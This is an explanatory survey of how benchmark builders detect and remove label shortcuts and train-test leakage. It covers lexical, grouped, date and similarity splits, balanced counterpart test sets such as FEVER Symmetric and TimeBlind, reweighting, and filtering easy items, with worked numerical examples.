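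In 2015, Omer Levy and colleagues found a weakness in classifiers that judge whether one word names a category containing another, as "animal" contains "dog". *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* explains that because "animal" pairs correctly with "cat", "dog" and "pig" in training, the classifier learns to accept any pair with "animal" as the category.

 

*Relational Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that such a model can accept "screen" as a kind of animal as readily as it accepts "dog". To prevent this, Levy and colleagues used a lexical split, in which no word occurs in both the training and test sets. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) also adopted this split.

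Each item in this task contains two words, and shared words link almost all the items into one group, so keeping connected groups whole would leave almost nothing to divide. Builders instead divide the vocabulary and discard every pair whose words fall in different parts. If they assign words at random, a part that receives a share *v* of the words keeps about *v*² of the pairs. A split with 70%, 25% and 5% of the remaining pairs therefore requires giving the three parts about 54%, 32% and 14% of the words, and it keeps only 41% of the original pairs.

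Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, kept 28,295 pairs in roughly those proportions and discarded many others. They also gave the validation set its own vocabulary, because they had found that tuning on a validation set containing training words rewarded memorisation and led to worse test results. They still defended random splits, because in ordinary use a new pair often contains a word from the training data, and having learned that "animal" usually names a category is then useful. *HyperLex* (2016), a dataset for a graded version of the task, comes with both kinds of split.

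**Templates.** A text-to-SQL system turns an English question into a database query in SQL. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that ordinary splits put different wordings of the same question in both the training and test sets. The paper's Advising dataset has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries when variables replace names and numbers. The paper proposed a query split, which keeps all the questions for each distinct query in the same set.

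Finegan-Dollak and colleagues tested how well a system could score on the ordinary split by only picking a query template from the training data and filling in the blanks. Their system was competitive with earlier ones on several datasets, although it cannot produce a new template and so must fail completely on the query split. Leading systems also did poorly on the query split. Other benchmark builders can repeat this check by writing a system that exploits only the grouping key and confirming that it fails on the grouped split.

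The key works only if the builder recognises when two values are equivalent. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues first put all the SQL into a standard form, but still found 141 sets of equivalent questions with different SQL in ATIS, a flight-booking dataset. Later builders chose coarser keys. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks table and column names, so that queries with the same structure stay together. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), a survey, describes a split that holds out whole databases. But a key can be too coarse. In WikiSQL, more than half of the 77,840 distinct queries share one structure, so grouping by structure would put all of those in the same part of the split.

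*On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP* (Larson, Lim and Leach, 2023) reports near-duplicates and shared templates across the training and test sets of RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. One placeholder page reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE" and appears mostly under "advertisement". A model trained on this page can label other copies of it without having learned what an advertisement looks like.

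**Annotators.** *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets written by crowd workers. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, 84 annotators wrote 5,457 questions, and one of them wrote 24%. BERT could often recognise the most productive annotators from their writing. Its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower on questions by five annotators absent from training than on random test sets of the same size. The drop appeared with all five sets of annotators tested, but each test set held only about 44 to 131 questions, so its size is uncertain. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, ranging from a 9.5-point drop to a 6.5-point gain.

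Accuracy might fall on questions from new authors just because those questions are harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most productive authors in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that author's items into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and barely changed on MNLI, a much larger inference dataset. The move should have made little difference if the items were just difficult, so on the first two datasets the model had learned something specific to the author. This could be the author's favourite topics as well as habits that give away the answer.

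**People and other entities.** For *Ampe-DB*, Biney and Aboah (2026) recorded 15 people playing ampe, a Ghanaian game in which two players jump and each puts out a leg. Models have to identify which of four left-right leg combinations a clip shows. Each clip contains two people, so grouping by participant links clips to one another, as with the phrases in item 5. Of the three test designs, the loosest only keeps exact copies of a clip in the same split. The second holds out pairs of players, but a player may appear in training with a different partner. The third holds out one player completely, but that player's partner may appear in training.

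The scores below are macro-F1, which averages over the four classes a measure that combines precision and recall:

| Model | Only copies kept together | New pair | New player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from the video | 0.955 | 0.418 | 0.384 |
| Body positions | 0.957 | 0.811 | 0.839 |
| Most common training class | 0.125 | 0.114 | 0.078 |

On the loosest split, the video and body-position models look equally good, but the other columns show that the video model depended much more on familiar players. Video includes clothing, faces and backgrounds, which can reveal the class in this dataset because two of the participants appear in only one of the four classes. Biney and Aboah did not establish which of these features the model used.

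Their validation data also misled them in a simpler task, judging whether the two legs matched. They used validation scores to set each model's weight. For one held-out player, the video model led by about 0.03 to 0.04 on validation, so it received all the weight. The combination scored 0.353 on that player, while body positions alone would have scored 0.917.

Examples can be grouped by source, such as a document, a website, a hospital or a video. Brown and colleagues grouped the VSI-Bench folds by scene, which cut the random forest's lead over guessing the most frequent answers almost in half.

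A date split trains on older items and tests on newer ones, so cues that have gone out of date don't raise the test score. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021) found that politicians' names predicted the label in collections of real and fake news. In headlines from 2007 to 2015, 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" were in fake items. In posts about COVID-19, the figure for "donald trump" was 98%.

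Most of the items had no date, so Murayama and colleagues compared whole datasets from different periods. A BERT model trained on the COVID-19 posts scored 96% on held-out posts from the same collection, while models trained on three older collections scored between 48% and 58% on those posts. The drop combines the effects of outdated names, a new subject and a different kind of text. Replacing each person's name with an office or occupation, such as "President of the United States", raised the score of one model trained on older data from 53% to 69%, so names probably explain part of the gap, but most of it remained.

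### Splitting by similarity, without a named key

Sometimes a builder has no list of phrases and no record of who wrote what. An encoder can still turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar items close together, and an algorithm can then separate the items by their position:

- **Clustering** gathers nearby items into clusters and assigns each cluster whole.
- **Distance methods** look for a test set as far as possible from the training set. A simple version holds out the items farthest from the average embedding.
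- **Graph cuts** link similar items and divide the collection where the links are weakest.
- **Likelihood splits** score each text with a language model and hold out the least likely ones. Every extra word lowers a text's total likelihood, so the builder should compare texts of similar length, or the test set will mostly contain long ones.

*Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) presents a software library with 31 splitting methods, including all of these. Larson and Shah note that drug-discovery benchmarks often group molecules by core structure, but molecules with different cores can still be very similar, so a recent study recommends clustering instead.

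Larson and Shah tested the methods on five text classification datasets. They embedded the texts with a fixed encoder, trained a linear classifier on 70% of them and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the score on a random split and how many points each method lowered that score. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

| Split | TREC (question types) | SST-2 (film reviews) | AG News (news topics) | CLINC-150 (user requests) | DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) |
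|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, score | 87.2 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| Farthest from the average | −35.5 | −29.1 | −25.8 | −8.4 | −8.5 |
| Graph cut | −36.1 | 0.0 | −32.7 | −12.9 | −12.1 |
| Whole clusters | −13.4 | −6.8 | −13.4 | −6.2 | −4.5 |
| Maximum statistical distance | −5.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −4.3 | −1.1 |

As a control, they divided every cluster proportionally between the two parts, and the score changed by at most 0.3 points. A method called minority-grow produced the largest drops on three of the datasets. But it starts from items whose labels differ from those of most items in their cluster, so it partly reverses the shortcut instead of only holding it out.

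The graph cut lowered the score on TREC by 36.1 points but did not lower it on SST-2, even though it separated SST-2 almost perfectly. Larson and Shah trained a classifier to tell the SST-2 training and test sets apart, and it reached an AUC of 0.995. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random test item above a random training item, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cut had mostly sorted the reviews by length. They averaged 7.2 words in the training set and 15.3 in the test set, and the sentiment classifier was about equally accurate on short and long sentences.

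A give-away phrase that occurs in both short and long reviews would end up in both parts of such a split. Distance between the parts therefore does not guarantee that a shortcut is gone, so anyone who makes a similarity split should count the known phrases in each part. A large drop in score does not prove that the shortcut is gone either, because methods that hold out unusual items may also collect garbled or mislabelled ones, which lower any model's score.

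The drop depends on the model too. Larson and Shah split the RVL-CDIP pages using embeddings of the page images. Holding out whole clusters lowered the score of a model that uses only the image by 24.3 points, and that of a model that also uses the text and layout by 14.9. The split separated the pages by appearance, so the second model may have dropped less because it could also use the text and layout.

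### Should builders re-split at random?

Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, worried about researchers who compare systems for years on one fixed split. They retrained six published part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on 20 random splits of the Wall Street Journal text that the field had long used. The ranking stayed mostly the same. But the Stanford tagger, which had a statistically significant lead over the LAPOS tagger on the standard split, had one on only one of the 20 random splits. On a re-annotated version of the text, Stanford was never significantly ahead and scored lower than LAPOS 14 times. Gorman and Bedrick recommended random splits for comparing systems.

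Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits overestimate how well models perform. For seven language tasks, they compared scores on random splits with scores on new text of the kind users would expect a system to handle, such as tweets from the following day or headlines from a later year. The random-split scores were too high on all seven tasks. One task was to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. BERT made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on new text.

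Søgaard and colleagues also tried testing on the longest sentences, and on a test set chosen to be far from the training data (a maximum-distance split). These splits predicted results on new text more accurately than random splits did, with mean squared errors of 0.015 and 0.011, compared with 0.030. The swapped-word task accounts for more than half of the random splits' error, but the three kinds of split rank in the same order without it. A harder split does not guarantee an accurate estimate, though, since the maximum-distance splits overestimated performance on four tasks and underestimated it on the other three.

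Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers had different aims. Gorman and Bedrick wanted to know whether one system's lead depends on which items are in the test set, and repeated random splits are a good way to find out. Søgaard and colleagues wanted to know how well a score predicts performance on new text. Repeated random splits cannot show this, because any shortcut appears in every part of every split, so 20 splits would produce similar, inflated scores.

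Gorman and Bedrick saw a hint of this themselves, as the taggers did slightly better on random splits than on the standard one, which holds out whole sections of the newspaper and so already works as a split by source. They noted that "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the standard test set. Shuffling individual sentences spread articles like this one across all parts of the split.

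Random splits can also mislead people about which system is better. Søgaard and colleagues found that removing the final layer of their tagger lowered its score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised its score on new text from 0.927 to 0.930. Drug-discovery benchmarks can have a similar problem. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports that an audit of 51 datasets found flaws, including leakage between training and test data, that can change which algorithms appear to work best.

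Later work on repeated sampling does not settle the question. Szymański and Gorman (2020) extended the random-split approach to several datasets to estimate how likely one model is to beat another. Liu and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Data-driven Model Generalizability in Crosslinguistic Low-resource Morphological Segmentation*, tested programs that divide words into meaningful parts in 11 languages and recommended using many random samples. But they also found that overlap in word parts between training and test data was one of the two strongest influences on how well results carried over. A benchmark builder can address both concerns by randomly assigning whole groups instead of single items, and repeating this many times.

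### A test case from chest X-rays

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) test random re-splitting in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, using a popular collection of children's chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The collection comes with 5,216 training images and 624 test images. Some researchers use the official test set, while others pool all the images and divide them again.

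Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish normal from pneumonia X-rays using only properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training images, but 0.496 on the official test set, which is no better than guessing. The normal and pneumonia images in the training set evidently differed in how they were stored or processed, and this difference did not carry over to the test set.

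About 89% of the pooled images come from the original training set, so the file-only classifier would probably score above 90% on a random re-split, even if it learned nothing about the official test images. Repeating the re-split 20 times would give much the same score, so Søgaard and colleagues are right, on this dataset, that random splits can inflate scores. Published studies that pooled the images report accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, while one of the best networks that Vangala and colleagues trained scored 85.8% on the official test set. The studies used different models and training methods, so the file shortcut may explain only part of that gap, or none of it.

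On the official test set, Vangala and colleagues' image networks caught nearly all the pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged a third or more of the normal images. These errors may reflect the file shortcut, but the study did not show that image networks use it. The training and test sets also differ most in their normal images. A classifier trained to tell training images from test images reached an AUC of 0.898 on the normal images and 0.664 on the pneumonia images. The released data do not show what caused this difference, and real differences between patients or equipment could have contributed.

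A grouped split removes only the shortcuts that are confined to individual groups. Holding out patients would not have exposed the problem here, because many patients' images shared a file format. Vangala and colleagues made their own validation set from patients who were not in the training set, but it came from the same pool and its images were almost indistinguishable from the training images.

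The dataset also supports Gorman and Bedrick's point about rankings. The AUCs of the eight pretrained networks on the official test set were within 0.026 of each other, and each had an uncertainty of about ±0.02, so one fixed test set of this size cannot show which network is best.

### What grouped splits cost

Besides the items it discards, a grouped split leaves the builder with less independent evidence than the number of items suggests. Baygin and colleagues give an approximation for the effective sample size:

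N_eff ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *N* is the number of items, *m* is the average number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With a correlation of 0.6, 600 recordings from 30 people are equivalent to about 48 independent observations. A builder should therefore report the number of groups in the test set and base the margin of error on groups.

Holding out whole groups can also make label shares uneven. This always happens when the groups are defined by give-away phrases, because a give-away phrase is by definition one that appears more often with one label than another. In the invented dataset of 4,000 claims, 160 of the 200 "never" claims are false, so a system that always answers "false" would score 80% on a test set made only of those claims. Putting the "never" claims in the training set is usually better. The remaining 3,800 claims are still 48%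 false, and none of them contains "never", so a model that learned to rely on the word gains nothing from it at test time.

Splits by person can be harder to arrange. In Ampe-DB, only six of the 15 players appear in all four classes, so Biney and Aboah could hold out only those six for the four-class test. Baygin and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to balance labels perfectly when groups have to stay whole.

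The hardest drawback to measure is that a new group also brings new subject matter. New authors write about different topics and later news covers different events, so a score may drop because the shortcut is gone, because the material is less familiar, or both. Running a shortcut-only model on the random and grouped splits helps to separate these causes. If that model beats chance on the random split but falls to chance on the grouped one, the grouped split has disabled at least the shortcuts the model can find. If the model keeps its score while the full system gets worse, unfamiliar material is the more likely cause.

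## Balancing each phrase across the labels in the test set

A balanced test set keeps a phrase but makes it useless as a clue, because the phrase occurs equally often with every label. A model that answers "false" whenever it sees "never" will be right on half of the claims containing that word, the same as guessing. A grouped split instead removes the phrase from the test set, often along with the subject matter that came with it.

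Builders can balance a test set by dropping or reweighting items they already have, or by writing new ones.

### Balancing with existing items

In the invented dataset of 4,000 claims, a random half set aside for testing has about 100 claims with "never", of which 80 are false and 20 are true. The builder can balance these by subsampling, which means dropping items at random until the counts match, so only 20 of the 80 false claims stay. The claims without "never" are 920 false and 980 true, so a claim without the word is slightly more likely to be true. Dropping 60 of those true claims evens these counts too and leaves 1,880 claims in the test set.

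Reweighting keeps every item but counts some more than others. If each true "never" claim counts four times as much as each false one, the two labels contribute equally to the score on "never" claims. If the model is about equally accurate on the true and the false claims, the weighted score is as precise as one from 64 equally weighted claims, compared with 40 after subsampling.

Suppose a model correctly labels 95% of the false "never" claims and 60% of the true ones. It scores 88% on the original mix and 77.5% on the balanced one.

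Both methods need enough items with the less common label. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 contradictions containing "nobody" in SNLI's training set, and only 13 items containing the word with another label. A balanced score for "nobody" would depend on how typical those 13 items are. When a phrase's labels are this lopsided, someone has to write new items.

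### Writing counterparts: FEVER Symmetric

Schuster and colleagues wrote counterparts for items from FEVER, the fact-checking dataset in which "did not" and similar phrases signal REFUTES. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that had the same label but expressed a contrary fact. They then swapped the evidence between the two pairs, which produced two more items with the opposite label:

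| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. (original) | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. (original) | REFUTES |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. (new) | He played for the Giants and no other team. (new) | REFUTES |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. (original) | He played for the Giants and no other team. (new) | SUPPORTS |
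| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. (new) | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. (original) | SUPPORTS |

Each claim now occurs twice, once with each label. If "did not" appears in *n* different claims, it appears in 2*n* items, *n* of which are labeled REFUTES. So p(REFUTES | "did not") is *n*/2*n*, or 0.5. The same holds for every other phrase in the claims or the evidence, including phrases that nobody thought to count. A model that sees only the claim and always gives the same answer to the same input gets half the items right, whether it relies on phrases or on knowledge of basketball.

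Schuster and colleagues started from 99 supported and 140 refuted claims and built a set of 956 items, four for each claim. They left out FEVER's third label, for claims with too little evidence, because such items are easy to generate. Two people labelled a random 285 of the items, agreed with the intended label 94% of the time, and reported typos or small grammatical errors in 2% of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.88.

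The table shows the accuracy of three models trained on ordinary FEVER data. NSMN was the leading system in FEVER's competition, and ESIM is an older neural network that compares two sentences.

| Model | FEVER development set | Newly generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

These drops are probably inflated by how Schuster and colleagues chose the 239 originals. They picked only items that NSMN had answered correctly, so that errors it was already making would not count toward the drop on the new pairs. But NSMN is more likely to be right when the phrases in a claim point to the right label, so the originals probably contain more than their share of such claims. Once the evidence is swapped, those phrases point to the wrong label. With randomly chosen originals, NSMN's 23-point drop would probably have been smaller. BERT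 and ESIM learned from the same training data, so the choice probably lowered their scores too, though by less.

The scores also cover only the generated pairs, which are not balanced by themselves. If these are the three new items in each group of four, each original claim appears only once, with its label reversed. A model that ignored the evidence and had answered the original correctly would get this item wrong and one of the two items with the new claim right, scoring one in three. NSMN scored 58.7%, well above that, so it was using the evidence to a considerable extent. Including the originals, all of which it had answered correctly, would raise its score to about 69%, compared with 50% for a model that ignored the evidence.

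Some of the drop may come from what the model already knows instead of from phrases. Magic Johnson did play for the Lakers, and a model that learned this in pretraining has to ignore it when the evidence says he played for the Giants. Schuster and colleagues wanted to test this ability because facts change. Their example is the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. But for a builder who only wants to measure how much "did not" inflates the score, false evidence adds a second possible cause of the drop.

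### Reweighting the training data

Writing counterparts for FEVER's whole training set would have cost too much, so Schuster and colleagues reweighted it. They gave each training item *i* an extra weight α*ᵢ* of zero or more and recalculated p(l|w) as if the item occurred 1 + α*ᵢ* times:

b(w, l) = Σ (1 + α*ᵢ*) over items with phrase w and label l ÷ Σ (1 + α*ᵢ*) over all items with phrase w

A claim contains many phrases but has only one weight, so simple ratios like the four-to-one above no longer work. Schuster and colleagues instead searched for the weights that minimised the sum, over all phrases, of each phrase's largest b(w, l), plus a penalty on large weights. During training, they multiplied each item's loss by 1 + α*ᵢ. According to their conference slides, the share of "did not" claims labelled REFUTES fell from 83% to 35%, and the share of "at least one" claims labelled SUPPORTS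 fell from 90% to 37%, compared with 33% for an even split across the three labels.

BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its accuracy on the old development set fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. We would expect both changes if the model relied less on phrases. In the old development set, 90% of "did not" claims are REFUTES, so a model that stops using the phrase loses some correct answers. In the new pairs, the phrase is useless or misleading, so ignoring it improves accuracy.

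Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) repeated the training with five random seeds and reported the results alongside their published code. Reweighting still raised average accuracy on the new pairs, from 57.5% to 61.6%, but did not lower it on the old development set, where it was 85.9% without reweighting and 86.0% with it. The earlier fall of 1.6 points may therefore have been ordinary variation between runs.

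A gain of about four points still leaves BERT far below its score on the old development set. Reweighting also may not remove much of what a model learns from phrases. Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI to balance all 3,866 words that appeared in it at least 100 times, which reduced the average gap between a word's label shares and an even split from 0.057 to 0.040. But models trained on the reweighted data were still significantly more accurate on test items when a suspect word came with its usual label than when it came with another. The same happened with a dataset of duplicate questions, but on a third dataset the fine-tuned models no longer showed a significant difference.

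Serrano and colleagues offer two explanations. First, heavily weighting a few unusual examples doesn't make them more varied, so the model still sees fewer kinds of examples for the rarer label. Second, balancing single words made two-word phrases less balanced. In a random sample of 200 of these phrases from SNLI, the average gap rose from 0.059 to 0.122. A model may therefore relearn the original patterns through longer phrases.

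### Mirroring whole items: ARCT

Niven and Kao could balance ARCT, the dataset about the assumptions behind arguments, without writing new warrants. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the dataset, had required every wrong warrant to be correct for the opposite claim. Niven and Kao therefore mirrored an item by negating the claim, keeping the reason and swapping which warrant was correct. In the item about Google, the new claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly. The reason is still that people can choose not to use it, but the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google.

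Most of the negated claims already existed in the dataset, and a native English speaker wrote the rest. Each warrant is now correct in one item and wrong in its mirrored partner, so "not" in a warrant no longer indicates the answer.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original training data and tested it on the combined original and mirrored items. Its best score across 20 runs fell from 77% to 53%, and its median fell from 71% to about 50%. A model that picks the same warrant in both versions of an item gets exactly one of them right, so BERT would score near 50% if it mostly ignored the change in the claim.

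That could happen because BERT relied on phrases in the warrants or because it couldn't handle the negated claims, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. The 2017 paper had tried adding mirrored items to the training data, and its models scored no better than chance on the original test set. The paper suggested that the models could not tell apart two claims with almost identical wording.

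Mirroring can also leave a shortcut intact if the shortcut involves both the claim and the warrant. The claim and the correct warrant both contain "not" in the original Google item, and neither does in the mirrored item. A model could get both items right without considering the reason, by choosing the warrant that contains "not" if the claim does and the other warrant if it doesn't.

Niven and Kao found that models trained on mirrored data scored above chance, and they attributed this to patterns that span the claim and the warrant. Training on the original data and testing on the mirrored set avoided the problem because these patterns were distributed differently in the two sets. When the training and test sets are both mirrored, a score above 50% is therefore not evidence of comprehension. A baseline trained on the claims and warrants, without the reasons, would show how much of the score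 such patterns can produce.

### Counterparts in newer benchmarks

Recent image and video benchmarks often include counterparts from the start. An early example is VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes how the builders of VQA 2.0 paired each question with a second image that had a different answer. A model can then no longer infer the answer to "Who is wearing glasses?" from the wording alone.

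Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TimeBlind*, balance both the questions and the videos. Each group contains two videos that look alike but differ in how something happens, such as a girl speeding up or slowing down as she walks, and two questions:

| | Does she gradually speed up? | Does she gradually slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| **Video in which she speeds up** | Yes | No |
| **Video in which she slows down** | No | Yes |

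Neither the question nor the video alone makes one answer more likely. TimeBlind has 600 such groups, or 2,400 items. Two annotators checked every group to confirm that the videos differed only in the intended way. GPT-5 answered 47.3% of the items correctly when given only the questions and 49.6% when the frames were shuffled, both close to chance. It scored 77.3% with the videos intact.

Li and colleagues also count a group as correct only if the model gets all four items right. Random guessing succeeds 6.25% of the time, and a model that always gives the same answer to the same question never succeeds. GPT-5 got 46.3% of the groups right and Gemini 3 Pro 48.2%, compared with 98.2% for people. These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

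TimeBlind interprets the difference between GPT-5's 77.3% accuracy on individual items and its 46.3% accuracy on groups as a sign of shortcuts. But a model with a 77.3% chance of answering each item correctly and independent errors would get every item right in only 36% of the groups. A lower group score alone is therefore not evidence of shortcuts. The near-chance scores without usable video are better evidence about which shortcuts TimeBlind contains.

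Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark about physical events, uses the same question for two nearly identical videos with different correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both videos (*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, 2026). *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that the best model at the time scored 40.2% and people scored 92.9%, with chance at 25%.

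Rewording alone can balance some items. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) turns one comparison into four by asking whether A matches B, whether A differs from B, and the same two questions with A and B swapped. Half the correct answers are then "yes" and half are "no", so a model that always answers "yes" has no advantage.

### Leaks that survive balancing

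Even when a test set has equal numbers of each label, a phrase can appear more often with one label than the other. The current version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, gives each of its 790 questions one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and vocabulary. It labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% when they removed the count of negation words.

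Balancing only negation would therefore have left other clues in place. Namjoo and colleagues also caution that negation is often appropriate here, because the natural reply to a misconception is to deny it.

Pairs of ordinary words can also reveal the label, like the code words that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI. In an example from Schwartz and Stanovsky, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A model that memorises these phrases labels them all correctly but would misread "not very good", because it learned that "very good" is positive.

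The builder has to decide which parts of an item should not predict the label on their own, and balance those. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that balancing every combination would leave a model with nothing to learn. In a test set, balancing complete items would mean giving the same item two different labels, and nobody could answer it reliably. FEVER Symmetric avoids this by balancing the claims and the evidence separately, while the combination of the two still determines the label.

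Even FEVER Symmetric has a possible leak of this kind. When the original claim was refuted, items whose two sentences are both original or both new are labeled REFUTES, and mixed items are labeled SUPPORTS. When the original claim was supported, the labels are reversed. Because 140 of the 239 groups began with a refuted claim, a model that could tell original sentences from new ones could score 59% by assuming every original claim was refuted. A model couldn't learn this from ordinary FEVER training data, but it could from tuning on part of the symmetric set. Starting from equal numbers of supported and refuted claims would remove the advantage.

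New items that read unnaturally are easier to tell from old ones. For multiple-choice tests, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) advises builders to use the same writer, or the same model and settings, for all parts of a question.

*Same Clip, Different Moment* (Vasileva, 2026) applies the same principle to 207 dashcam clips of accidents. It tests whether six road-monitoring models stop warning of danger when an editing program removes the road user who caused it. Editing leaves traces, so if the removal clips were compared with untouched ones, a difference in warnings could be a reaction to those traces. Vasileva therefore compares them with clips in which the program only changed the road user's colour.

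Removing the danger lowered the models' warning rates just before impact by 16 to 62 percentage points. Two people then checked whether each edit had worked. The reduction was 17 to 77 points where the danger had been removed successfully, and there was no effect where the removal had failed. A failed edit leaves the danger visible, so the item is mislabelled. Written counterparts need the same check, since a careless rewrite may not change the answer.

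Builders who generate items with software can check them exactly. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) made 108 pairs of records of failed AI agent runs. Both runs in a pair had the same kind of fault, but it started at different steps. Zhu and Pu confirmed that hiding the fields describing the agent's decisions made the two records identical, so only those fields could distinguish them.

Counterparts must also stay in the same part of the split. If the Magic Johnson claim is labelled REFUTES in the training set and SUPPORTS in the test set, a model that memorised the training label will get the test item wrong. Its score can fall below chance for reasons unrelated to its fact-checking ability. A model could also learn to give the opposite of an answer it remembers.

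Namjoo and colleagues kept both answers to each TruthfulQA question in the same fold for this reason. Schuster and colleagues later released a larger version of FEVER Symmetric, split into 708 validation and 712 test items. Both numbers are multiples of four, which is consistent with keeping each group of four together. The margin of error for the original set should be calculated from its 239 groups, not its 956 items.

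### Choosing the test distribution

Balancing changes the mix of items, and for some measures this can reverse the result. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) shows this with a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. More than 90% of the nurses in the dataset are women. Orgad and Belinkov tested the model on the original test set and on two balanced versions with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, one made by subsampling and the other by repeating items.

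One of their measures was precision, which for nurses is the share of people labelled as nurses who are nurses. For each occupation, they subtracted the model's precision for men from its precision for women, then checked whether this gap grew with the occupation's share of women in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.89 after subsampling and −0.80 after repeating items. In occupations where women were common, the model therefore seemed more precise for women on the original set but less precise for them on the balanced sets.

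Suppose, for example, that a model correctly labels 90% of female nurses and 60% of male nurses, and mislabels 10% of female doctors and 2% of male doctors as nurses. The original test set has 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses and 1,000 doctors of each sex. The balanced test set has only 100 female nurses.

| Test set | Group | Nurses labelled "nurse" | Doctors labelled "nurse" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
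| Original | Women | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| Original | Men | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Balanced | Women | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Balanced | Men | 60 | 20 | 75% |

The model too readily labels women as nurses. In the original test set, most of these guesses are right because there are so many female nurses. Balancing removes most of the female nurses but none of the female doctors, so errors make up a larger share of these guesses.

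Orgad and Belinkov prefer balanced test sets for measuring a model's bias, and the same reasoning applies to phrases. A balanced set better shows whether a model relies on "did not" instead of the evidence. But someone who uses the model on biographies like those in the original set will see the original precision if the mix stays the same. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that common associations, such as the assumption that a person who receives a gift is happy, are useful when context is missing. A model gets no credit for such assumptions on a balanced set, even where they would usually be right.

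Some measures barely depend on this choice. In both versions of the invented example, the model recognises 90% of the real nurses who are women and 60% of those who are men. In Orgad and Belinkov's data, the corresponding correlation was 0.78 on the original set and 0.75 on both balanced sets. A benchmark builder can therefore report accuracy separately for each combination of phrase and label, like the 95% and 60% for "never" claims earlier, so that readers can calculate the score for whatever mix they expect.

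## Removing test items that can be answered from the shortcut alone

Balancing a phrase often means writing new items. It takes less work to delete the items that a system could answer through the shortcut and score systems on the rest, called the filtered test set. In the simplest version, the builder trains a partial-input baseline, runs it once on the test set and deletes every item it answers correctly.

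### Easy and hard subsets

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, divided SNLI's test set this way. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses in the training set, and it labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly without seeing a premise. They called those items easy and the others hard, then tested three inference systems that read both sentences:

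| System | All items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

These systems, now obsolete, scored 21 to 23 points lower on the hard items. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the systems relied heavily on give-aways in the hypothesis. The gap probably overstates that reliance, because phrases in the hard items often point to the wrong label. *HypoNLI* (2020) gives an example in which a bare-chested man fits his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis, that a gentleman "with no chest hair" wrangles his way through a toilet seat, is labeled entailment. But in the training data, 82.7% of hypotheses with "no" are contradictions and 82.4% of those with "his way" are neutral.

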